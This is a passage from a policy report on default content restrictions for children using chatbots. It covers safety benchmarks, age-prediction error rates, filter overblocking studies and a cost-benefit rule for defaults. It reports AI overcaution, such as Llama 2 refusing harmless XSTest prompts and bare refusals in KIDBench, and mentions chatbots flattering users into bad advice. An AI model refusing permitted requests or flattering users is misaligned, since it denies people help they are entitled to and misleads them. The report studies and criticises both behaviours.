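Yu and colleagues count a chatbot giving relationship advice as a type of risk, but a teenager who asks how to apologise to a girlfriend might find the answer helpful. Such differences over what counts as risky may be one reason existing filters did badly on their data. The researchers measured performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of risky exchanges that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct (1 is perfect). OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.09, the best existing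 filter 0.73, and the researchers' own filter 0.88. Their filter had a large advantage because it was trained on their labels and the test measured agreement with their view of risk.

When an AI model judges the answers, the test results also depend on that model's opinions. Arif and colleagues compared seven candidate judges and chose one that gave lower scores on average than the other six. They note that a stricter judge is not necessarily more accurate, but think strictness is useful when a missed danger could be serious. A stricter judge will also mark down more acceptable answers.

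Sensible criteria can conflict. Telling a child to talk to a parent is usually good advice, but not if the parent is causing harm. Arif and colleagues examined 65 responses to questions suggesting that a family member might be causing harm. A quarter recommended a parent or other relative without any caveat, and fewer than a third explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved.

### Whether the benchmarks count needless refusals

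Jiao and colleagues worry that models refuse harmless questions and stifle learning, but all 200 prompts in their benchmark are designed to provoke an unsafe answer. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a model refuses a child's harmless request, and a model that refused everything could score very well despite being useless.

Xing and colleagues tested 47 fairly small models, and two versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, ranked highest. Llama 2 was known for excessive caution. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) asked models harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. This is a reason not to treat the top-ranked model as the best one for children, though it doesn't prove that Xing and colleagues rewarded needless refusals, because they also scored educational value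 and emotional support.

Xing and colleagues also found that more interactive models tended to be less appropriate for the user's age (a correlation of -0.48). This could mean lively conversation leads models into unsuitable material, or that the judge preferred cautious answers. Some details of the paper are unreliable, since the prompts listed in its categories add up to 1,186, not 1,283. Forty of the prompts concern children aged 7 to 12 imitating violent games, but the test was designed to catch unsafe answers, so it does not measure whether models refuse harmless play, such as a game of knights.

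KIDBench comes closest to counting needless refusals. It includes ordinary requests for information, and its judge records when a model refuses without offering guidance. Without a hint about age, models did this in 25% of all responses and 84% of responses about self-harm. A bare refusal arguably leaves a child who asks about self-harm worse off than a slightly too detailed explanation would.

Researchers could borrow the method of *XSTest*, which pairs harmless requests with similar but dangerous ones. A version for teenagers might pair a request for a story with a bloody sword fight with a request for help planning an attack on a classmate. A good model would write the story and refuse to help with the attack. Researchers would count refusals of harmless requests separately from responses that help with dangerous ones.

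A larger share of a filter's alarms are false when most conversations are harmless. The filter trained by Yu and colleagues caught 89% of risky exchanges, and 88% of its alarms were correct. Assuming half of the test exchanges were risky, it wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless ones. The researchers labeled only 23% of the real conversations that young people gave them as risky. At that rate, about three in ten alarms would be false. The proportion would be higher among children who mostly ask about homework.

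### How many people age prediction misplaces

The same arithmetic applies to predicting age. The only public error rate for OpenAI's age-prediction system comes from a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Journal found that the system had "at times" mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites the same figure from the same report, so it is not independent confirmation.

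There is no equivalent figure for adults mistaken for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, which shows that these mistakes happen but not how often.

The example below uses the reported 12% and assumes one million accounts, 10% of which belong to minors, and a system that mistakes 5% of adults for minors.

| | Adult version | Teen version | Total |
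|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 12,000 | 88,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 855,000 | 45,000 | 900,000 |
| All accounts | 867,000 | 133,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system misclassifies a smaller share of adults than of minors, but there are nine times as many adults, so adults hold about a third of the accounts in the teen version (45,000 of 133,000). Their share would fall to 9% if the system misclassified only 1% of adults, and they would outnumber the minors in the teen version if it misclassified 10%.

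The estimate of 12,000 missed minors may be too high or too low. The Decoder combines the 12% error rate with an estimate of 100 million underage users a week and concludes that millions of teenagers could get into an adult mode. But teenagers who give their real age get the teen version without any age prediction. A 2022 survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had registered as 18 or older. If minors lied to ChatGPT at that rate, and the system missed 12% of those who lied, about 4,000 of the 100,000 minors would get the adult version. The number would be higher if minors who lie are harder to detect.

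The 12% is also an average, and 17-year-olds are presumably much easier to mistake for adults than 13-year-olds. Missing a 17-year-old three months from adulthood matters less than missing a 13-year-old. A company that wanted outsiders to judge its system would publish the error rate for each year of age and how long each prediction took.

Estimating age from a person's face helps only partly. In tests published in 2024 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even the best software was off by about three years on average, which is not accurate enough to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

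### Home internet filters

Przybylski and the internet researcher Victoria Nash tested home internet filters in *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017). Interviewers asked parents in 1,030 British families whether they used a filter, and asked their children, aged 12 to 15, about upsetting experiences online. Przybylski and Nash found convincing evidence that the filters did not protect the children from such experiences.

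In a second paper, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash studied whether filters reduce young people's exposure to sexual material. An exploratory analysis of European data suggested a small benefit, but a preregistered British study found none. They estimated that 17 to 77 households would need a filter to prevent one young person from seeing sexual material.

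These studies compared families that had chosen filters with families that had not, so they have the same weakness as surveys of violent games. Parents may install a filter after their child has already run into trouble, which would make filters look less effective than they are. A home filter also doesn't cover a friend's phone. A safeguard inside a chatbot would apply to a teenager's account on any device, though the teenager could still switch to a different chatbot.

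### Health information lost to school and library filters

Stricter filtering can block much more useful material while catching hardly any more pornography. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues showed this in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002). They imitated teenagers' searches on 24 health topics, then tested seven filters, most of them common in schools and libraries, on the resulting websites.

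| Filter setting | Pornography blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Moving the filters from their loosest to their tightest setting blocked another 4% of the pornography and another 23% of the health information. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about one in ten health sites found by searching for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" or "gay".

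The filters in that study are more than twenty years old, but overblocking has continued. In 2024 the news organisation The Markup examined records from 16 American school districts and found that some had blocked sex education and suicide-prevention sites, including one for young people who are gay, lesbian or transgender. The federal law behind most school filtering only requires schools to block obscene or otherwise harmful images.

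A chatbot should be able to do better, because it can interpret a whole question instead of reacting to a word or a web address. Common Sense Media's assessment is somewhat encouraging, since ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay with the supposed teenagers but generally gave them age-appropriate advice on puberty and coming out. The assessment doesn't report how often ChatGPT declined to answer harmless sexual health questions, so it has no figure to compare with the 24%.

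### How rarely parents and teenagers change settings

Parents seldom use the controls companies offer. Britain's four largest internet providers asked new customers whether they wanted a free family filter. Ofcom reported in 2014 that between 4% and 8% accepted at three of the providers, and 36% accepted at TalkTalk, which had promoted its filter for longer. Many of these customers had no children at home, so the figures understate the share of parents who accepted.

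Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenage accounts were linked to a parent's, or about 2% of the roughly 20 million American teenagers on the app. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022, and that few of their parents who used it had adjusted any settings.

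People often keep a default even when changing it is easy and the decision is important. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they were donors unless they opted out. In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies and found a fairly large average effect (d = 0.68), though it varied a great deal between studies. Defaults had more influence when people took them as a recommendation from whoever had set them. Parents may treat a company's teen settings the same way, assuming that experts chose them.

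Teenagers who want a more violent story have more reason to get around a default than most people have to change their default organ donation status. Even so, Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the default restrictions on Instagram's teen accounts. Those teenagers needed a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so the figure does not show that they liked them. It also leaves out teenagers who had registered as adults.

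OpenAI also relies on linked parents, because only they can turn off the teen version's limits on sensitive content. If parents link their accounts as rarely as they did on Snapchat, about 98% of teenagers in the teen version will have no parent who can change OpenAI's default.

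## Choosing a default when the harm is uncertain

A developer has to choose a default before the missing studies exist. A simple rule can at least show what that choice depends on. For one kind of content and one age group, restrict if:

p × H × q > B

Here p is the probability that the content is harmful, H is the average loss per user if it is, q is the share of that loss the restriction would prevent, and B is the average value that blocked users lose. The rule and its example numbers are this report's own reasoning, and no study has estimated them.

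H and B need a common unit. Suppose one unit is what a typical 14-year-old loses when a chatbot declines to act out stories, so B = 1, and suppose the restriction prevents half of any harm, so q = 0.5. If the harm would be 20 times as bad as losing the stories (H = 20), the restriction prevents an expected loss of 10p, which is worth it when p, the probability of harm, is above 0.1. If H = 2, the expected loss prevented is p, which can't exceed 1, so the restriction never prevents more loss than it causes, even if the content is certainly harmful.

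Two people can agree that there is a 15% chance of harm and still reach opposite decisions, because one thinks the harm would be serious and the other thinks it would be mild.

The value of q depends on where blocked teenagers go. Koh (2026) warns in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that without consistent age checks, users will move to the chatbots with the fewest restrictions. If enough did this to lower q from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold for p at H = 20 would rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

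B should include what adults lose when the system misclassifies them as minors. In the earlier illustration of age prediction, 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults got the teen version, or about one adult for every two minors. If each adult lost as much as each minor, B would rise to about 1.5 per minor, and the threshold at H = 20 and q = 0.5 would rise to 0.15.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses, so it could permit something wrong if enough people enjoyed it. Sexual roleplay with a 9-year-old would be wrong even if p were zero, because the child cannot consent. Rights can also count against a restriction. A 14-year-old has a right to know how contraception works, whatever the average effect of withholding that information.

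Averages also hide unfairness. A safeguard that blocks advice about coming out causes a small average loss across all teenagers but a large one for the few who have nobody else to ask. Similarly, violent roleplay might not affect most teenagers but make a few angry ones worse.

The hardest problem is estimating H and B, because there is no agreed way to weigh frightening a child against preventing a story from being written. Companies that fear lawsuits also have a reason to exaggerate H. The rule is most useful when any reasonable estimates of H and B would give the same answer.

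### Five requests at three ages

The table applies the rule, together with the arguments about rights, to five requests.

| Request | Age 9 | Age 14 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War history with casualties | Answer, without gruesome detail | Answer | Answer |
| Bloody story | Write a milder version | Write it, without extreme gore | Write it |
| First-person violent roleplay | Cartoonish play only | Uncertain | Probably allow |
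| Sexual health information | Answer in simple terms | Answer | Answer |
| Sexual roleplay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Answering questions about war history remains the better default across the whole plausible range of evidence. A pupil who cannot ask why so many soldiers died at the Somme loses help with schoolwork and some understanding of the world, so B might be 5. With q = 0.5, a restriction would be justified only if p × H exceeded 10, and no research on violent media suggests that reading about a battle does nearly that much harm. For a 9-year-old, the chatbot can give the number of dead without describing the wounds, and the child loses very little.

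Crude safeguards also block educational and harmless material. EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that a filter at one high school blocked half the web pages on firearms in the curriculum, 36% of those on the Ku Klux Klan and 46% of pages on pogo sticks.

The case for sexual health information is just as firm. In the 2002 test, school and library filters blocked a government page on sexually transmitted diseases and another on birth control, among other sites (The Advocate, 2002). Caroline Richardson, who co-wrote the study, said many teenagers don't ask their doctors about sex because they are embarrassed or worried about confidentiality (KFF Health News, *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says*). The strongest reason to hold back with a 9-year-old is that some parents want to explain these things themselves. But a short, accurate answer about where babies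 come from leaves them plenty to explain, and a child who is being abused may need the right words to tell someone.

The research on aggression gives little reason to refuse a teenager the bloody story. If the whole link is causal and applies to text, as the earlier estimate assumes, a stricter default would mean about 320 fewer highly aggressive teenagers in a million. If all million wanted such stories, the default would refuse about 3,100 teenagers for each case it prevented, so it would be justified only if preventing one case mattered more than their combined loss. If there were only a 30% chance that the link is causal, the number refused per expected case prevented would be about 10,400.

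A 9-year-old is a different case because the main risk is fright, which is more likely and easier to see than a change in character. A milder story still has the dragon and the sword, so B is small, and the milder default is justified even if violent media have no effect on aggression. How much blood is suitable for a 14-year-old is a question of norms, so it can't be settled by estimating p.

The case for refusing sexual roleplay with users aged 9 or 14 does not depend on the rule. The argument from consent is weaker at 17, especially in countries where a 17-year-old can legally have sex. Refusing a 17-year-old therefore rests more on a norm about where childhood ends and on the difficulty of telling a 17-year-old from a 15-year-old. Both are good reasons to refuse, but neither shows that the roleplay would harm a 17-year-old.

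### Violent roleplay at 14

The answer for first-person violent roleplay depends on a guess. The table below uses three sets of assumptions, each of which an informed person could hold, with B = 1.

| View of the evidence | p | H | q | Expected loss prevented | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.03 | Allow |
| Middle | 0.15 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Allow |
| Worried | 0.30 | 20 | 0.7 | 4.2 | Restrict |

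The expected loss prevented is 140 times as large in the last row as in the first. Surveys that compare each teenager with themselves over time suggest that p is low, but they covered games, and nobody has tested whether acting out fights with a chatbot is more harmful than playing violent games.

A partial limit may do better than a complete ban. Suppose the chatbot acts out the fight but avoids extreme gore, refuses to name a real classmate as the victim and does not insult the user. If this prevents half as much harm as a ban, with a fifth of the loss to teenagers, the partial limit is best on the middle view, because the harm prevented (0.3) is greater than the loss (0.2). On the worried view, a full ban is still best, with a net benefit of 3.2 (4.2 − 1) compared with 1.9 (2.1 − 0.2) for the partial limit. On the sceptical view, it is best to have no limit.

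OpenAI's ban on non-graphic fights is therefore defensible, but only under fairly pessimistic assumptions about harm. The case for the partial limit seems even stronger at 17, because users near adulthood have a stronger claim to choose their own fiction and can get violent games more easily.

### Precaution and restraint

Much of the policy argument is about who bears the burden of proof. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared how the US Surgeon General's office, the National Academies and the American Psychological Association had reviewed research on social media and adolescent health. The Surgeon General's office found too little evidence to conclude that social media were safe enough, and called for tighter limits on children's access. The National Academies, which advise the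 government on science, found that the evidence did not show that social media changed adolescents' health at the population level, and cautioned against strict age limits.

The reports relied on similar types of research, although only four of the 617 journal articles they cited appeared in all three. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski attribute the different conclusions mainly to how each body framed and combined the studies. Przybylski has long been a sceptic in these disputes, and one researcher did most of the qualitative coding, but the contrast between the two official conclusions is clear from their wording.

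Those who favour precaution would put the burden of proof on the company. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* calls for "not panic, but precaution" and says nobody under 18 should use AI companions in their current form. The organisation's founder, James Steyer, says most toys must pass safety tests before they go on sale, while AI still lacks meaningful safeguards for children. This is a strong argument for testing chatbots before release, but a weaker guide to what they should then be allowed to write. A laboratory can check a toy for lead, but nobody has an equally quick test for whether a story harms a child's character.

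OpenAI takes a similar position on teenagers. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that the company puts "safety ahead of privacy and freedom" for them. He admitted that these principles conflict and that not everyone would agree with how OpenAI had resolved the conflict. As an example of the freedom teenagers lose, he wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even in creative writing.

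That example also illustrates the best-known criticism of precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A refusal might keep a suicidal teenager from dwelling on a method, but it might also silence a 15-year-old writing about a friend's death, or send that teenager to a chatbot with no safeguards. A rule that forbids all plausible risks therefore gives no basis for deciding whether to refuse.

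The criticism is compatible with the milder idea that a small chance of a very bad outcome (small p and large H in the decision rule) can justify a restriction. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that precaution can work as a kind of insurance and draw attention to neglected problems. Precaution goes wrong when people treat p as 1 until someone proves otherwise, or ignore B.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) warns lawmakers against moral panic and tells them not to restrict content. She asks whether a conversation about a violent historical event would count as a "violent conversation", and expects that vague legal duties would make companies block useful material to avoid lawsuits. She also rejects comparisons with tobacco, because tobacco harms every child who smokes it, whereas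 chatbots differ from one another.

Elson and Ferguson argue in *Gun violence and media effects* that blaming the media for violence is attractive partly because governments could, in theory, easily regulate what media companies produce. But whether media causes violence doesn't depend on how easy it is to regulate.

Restraint is more convincing as advice to governments than to companies. A legislature can decide not to pass a law, but a company has to choose a default, and a permissive default also needs a justification. Ambrose accepts that children have reached sexual, violent and suicidal material on chatbots and that some came to serious harm. Her defence of flattering chatbots is the weakest part of her report. It relies on the finding that users prefer these chatbots even when the chatbots give bad advice, which shows only that users like flattery.

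Waiting for better evidence can also suit technology companies. According to the University of Cambridge, the psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist Nathan Matias argue that these companies withhold data and money from safety research and then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to act. They propose a system of "minimum viable evidence", which would let researchers start testing protective measures before proving harm. It would require even less evidence if a company obstructed independent research. This threshold is sensible for running a test, but a permanent restriction should require more evidence.

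### Children's rights and parental choice

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which interprets the UN's convention on children's rights, asks governments in *General comment No. 25* (2021) to protect children from harmful content while respecting their right to information. The comment lists violent and sexual content among the risks and allows precautionary measures. But it says that filters should block only harmful material, and that any restriction on children's expression should be lawful, necessary and proportionate. It also says that protection should change as children become more capable, which is hard to reconcile with a single default for everyone under 18.

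These principles give no guidance on what to do when nobody knows whether the material is harmful. A ban on violent roleplay is proportionate if p and H are high, but not if they are low. The committee's most useful demands are about procedure. It wants companies to assess how their products affect children's rights and publish the results, and it wants the reasons for a restriction explained to children in language they can understand. Five years later, the 5Rights Foundation (2026), a children's rights group, said in a joint letter that the rapid spread of AI had worsened the commercial exploitation of children.

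The procedure for setting defaults matters because parents cannot object to a rule they don't know about. Meta's old rule on romantic conversations with minors was secret until Reuters uncovered the internal document that contained it, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children*.

Others would leave the decision to parents, who know whether their child is easily frightened. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026) quotes a lawsuit in which a Character.AI chatbot asked a boy whether his parents were trying to "kill your hobbies". Parents cannot respond to such a message unless they know about it. The institute wants Congress to require regular safety disclosures and custodial accounts, which parents would control.

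Leaving the choice to parents works badly as the only policy because so few of them use the controls. It can also fail the children who most need privacy. Ambrose, who favours parental controls, notes that young people ask chatbots about their sexuality and health because they feel unsafe discussing these subjects at home, and that some parents do not want what is best for their children.

EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026) objects that a proposed American law requiring parental supervision would impose the same monitoring system on parents who supervise their children in very different ways. In the Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* (2026), a father says he screens his own children's apps but thinks the same caution would make bad national policy. Both objections apply less to a default that parents can change. But most parents never change it, so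 the company still decides for them.

### Lessons for developers

The long dispute over media violence suggests several habits that would help developers, although each has a drawback.

A company should not justify a rule with overstated science, as professional bodies repeatedly did with violent games. Elson, Ferguson and colleagues reviewed 24 policy statements on media effects and judged that 19 exaggerated the effects and 22 made the evidence seem more consistent than it was, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *AMPPS Review Shows Shortcomings in Policy Statements*. The strongest objection is that people may ignore a rule if its makers admit they cannot prove it prevents harm. Film boards manage without claiming such proof, and OpenAI could do the same for gore.

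Researchers inside a company should choose the outcome, and the smallest effect that would change the default, before they look at any data. The best-known example of what can go wrong otherwise is the many ways researchers have scored noise blasts. Surveys have the same problem. Przybylski and Weinstein describe how different papers used the same data on Singaporean children but calculated exposure to violent games differently. One version included a question about characters hurting each other's feelings. The main risk of fixing everything in advance is that a team may miss a harm it did not expect, or choose a measure that is unlikely to find any. Independent researchers should therefore help choose the measure, and the team should still report unexpected findings, labelled as unexpected. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, argue that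 correcting the known faults of earlier research is the best preparation for the coming studies of AI and young people.

Outside researchers also need usage data, including the chatbots' replies, which the American keystroke study lacked. Privacy is a serious objection, because a teenager's conversations may reveal a crush, an illness or abuse at home. For many questions, researchers would need only labels, such as whether a session contained violence and who introduced it. They could analyse these on the company's own computers without taking copies of any conversations. The company would still control what they saw, so an independent auditor should check the labels.

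Graded settings are usually better than a single strict one, and KFF, which sponsored the filter study, drew the same lesson from it in *See No Evil* (2002). But even the intermediate setting blocked 20% to 27% of the harmless results for search terms such as "condoms" and "gay", according to PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002).

Chatbots make grading harder because, as *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics points out, they have no existing library of content to screen in advance. Their settings have to describe behaviour instead, for example "will act out fights but not describe wounds". The main objection to these settings is that few parents will ever change them. That is a reason to choose the default carefully and keep the number of levels small, but families who want to change the settings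 should be able to do so and to reverse the change.

Zhang Renwen, a Singaporean researcher whom Koh quotes, would go further and make youth safety filters the default for everyone. This would protect minors whom age prediction misses, and adults could presumably turn the filters off. But many adults never change a default, so they would lose some harmless material without choosing to. A 14-year-old could also turn the filters off unless the company checked ages at that point.

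Developers should publish how often a safeguard misses what it should catch and how often it blocks what it should allow. OpenAI has published neither figure for its age prediction. Companies may fear that publishing these figures will help teenagers evade the system or help parents' lawyers. The first fear is mostly unfounded, because error rates by age would not reveal which signals the system uses. The second is reasonable, because a company that published its mistakes would look worse than a rival that hid them. A regulator could solve this by requiring the same figures from every company.

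Every default should also have a review date. The American Psychological Association's 2005 statement on violent games stood for ten years. AI products change much faster than games did, so a year would be a reasonable interval. Frequent reviews could confuse families and give lobbyists regular chances to weaken protections. To limit this, the company could say in advance what evidence would lead it to tighten or loosen the default, and change it only if such evidence appears.

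### Learning from changes to defaults

A company that is unsure about a default can change it for some users first and measure what happens. The decision rule gives a rough estimate of the value of such a test. On the middle view of violent roleplay at 14, the best choice without further evidence is to allow it. If the company then learned that the roleplay was harmful, restricting it would prevent a loss of 4 units per teenager and cause a loss of 1, for a net gain of 3. The chance that the roleplay is harmful is 15%, so perfect information would be worth 0.45 units per teenager.

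Real studies make mistakes. If a study had an 80% chance of detecting a real harm and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would be worth about 0.32 units:

0.15 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.85 × 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.32

For a million teenagers who roleplay, the study's value equals what 320,000 of them would lose under a ban. If H were 2, the study would have no value for this decision because its result could not change what the company does. The losses from a restriction would outweigh its benefits even if the harm were certain.

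The most direct method is a randomised trial like the one proposed earlier for violent roleplay. But Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) warn in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that reviews of social media research have relied too heavily on such trials, which tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Part of the difficulty is that people influence one another. If violent roleplay changed how a group of friends treated each other, a boy with the strict default would still be affected through friends who had the permissive one, and the trial would underestimate the harm.

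Staging the change by region can reduce this problem, because friends would mostly switch together. The company might introduce the stricter default in one region in January, another in April and a third in July, then compare each region with those still waiting. But regions differ and have their own events, such as school holidays or a highly publicised crime, so the company would need many regions to separate these from the effect of the default.

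Both methods have the same ethical limits. The company should compare only defaults that it could defend to the parents of every child in the study. It could compare acting out a bloodless fight with offering to write it as a story, but it could not give gorier material to 9-year-olds or sexual roleplay to any minor. Sexual health information should stay available to everyone, because withholding it for an experiment would deprive some teenagers of help they need.

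Companies already change defaults without asking permission, and measuring the effect with simple counts, such as how many stories the chatbot declines to write, makes this no worse. Asking teachers whether a teenager has been fighting is much more intrusive and should require consent from both the teenager and a parent. If either refuses, the teenager should still get one of the two defaults, but nobody should collect extra data about them.

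An independent panel should be able to stop the study if distress or threats rise in either group. It should monitor the stricter group as closely as the other, since blocked teenagers may move to an app that will role-play anything. The company should also commit to publishing the results before it knows them, because otherwise it could publish only the trials that favour its current default.
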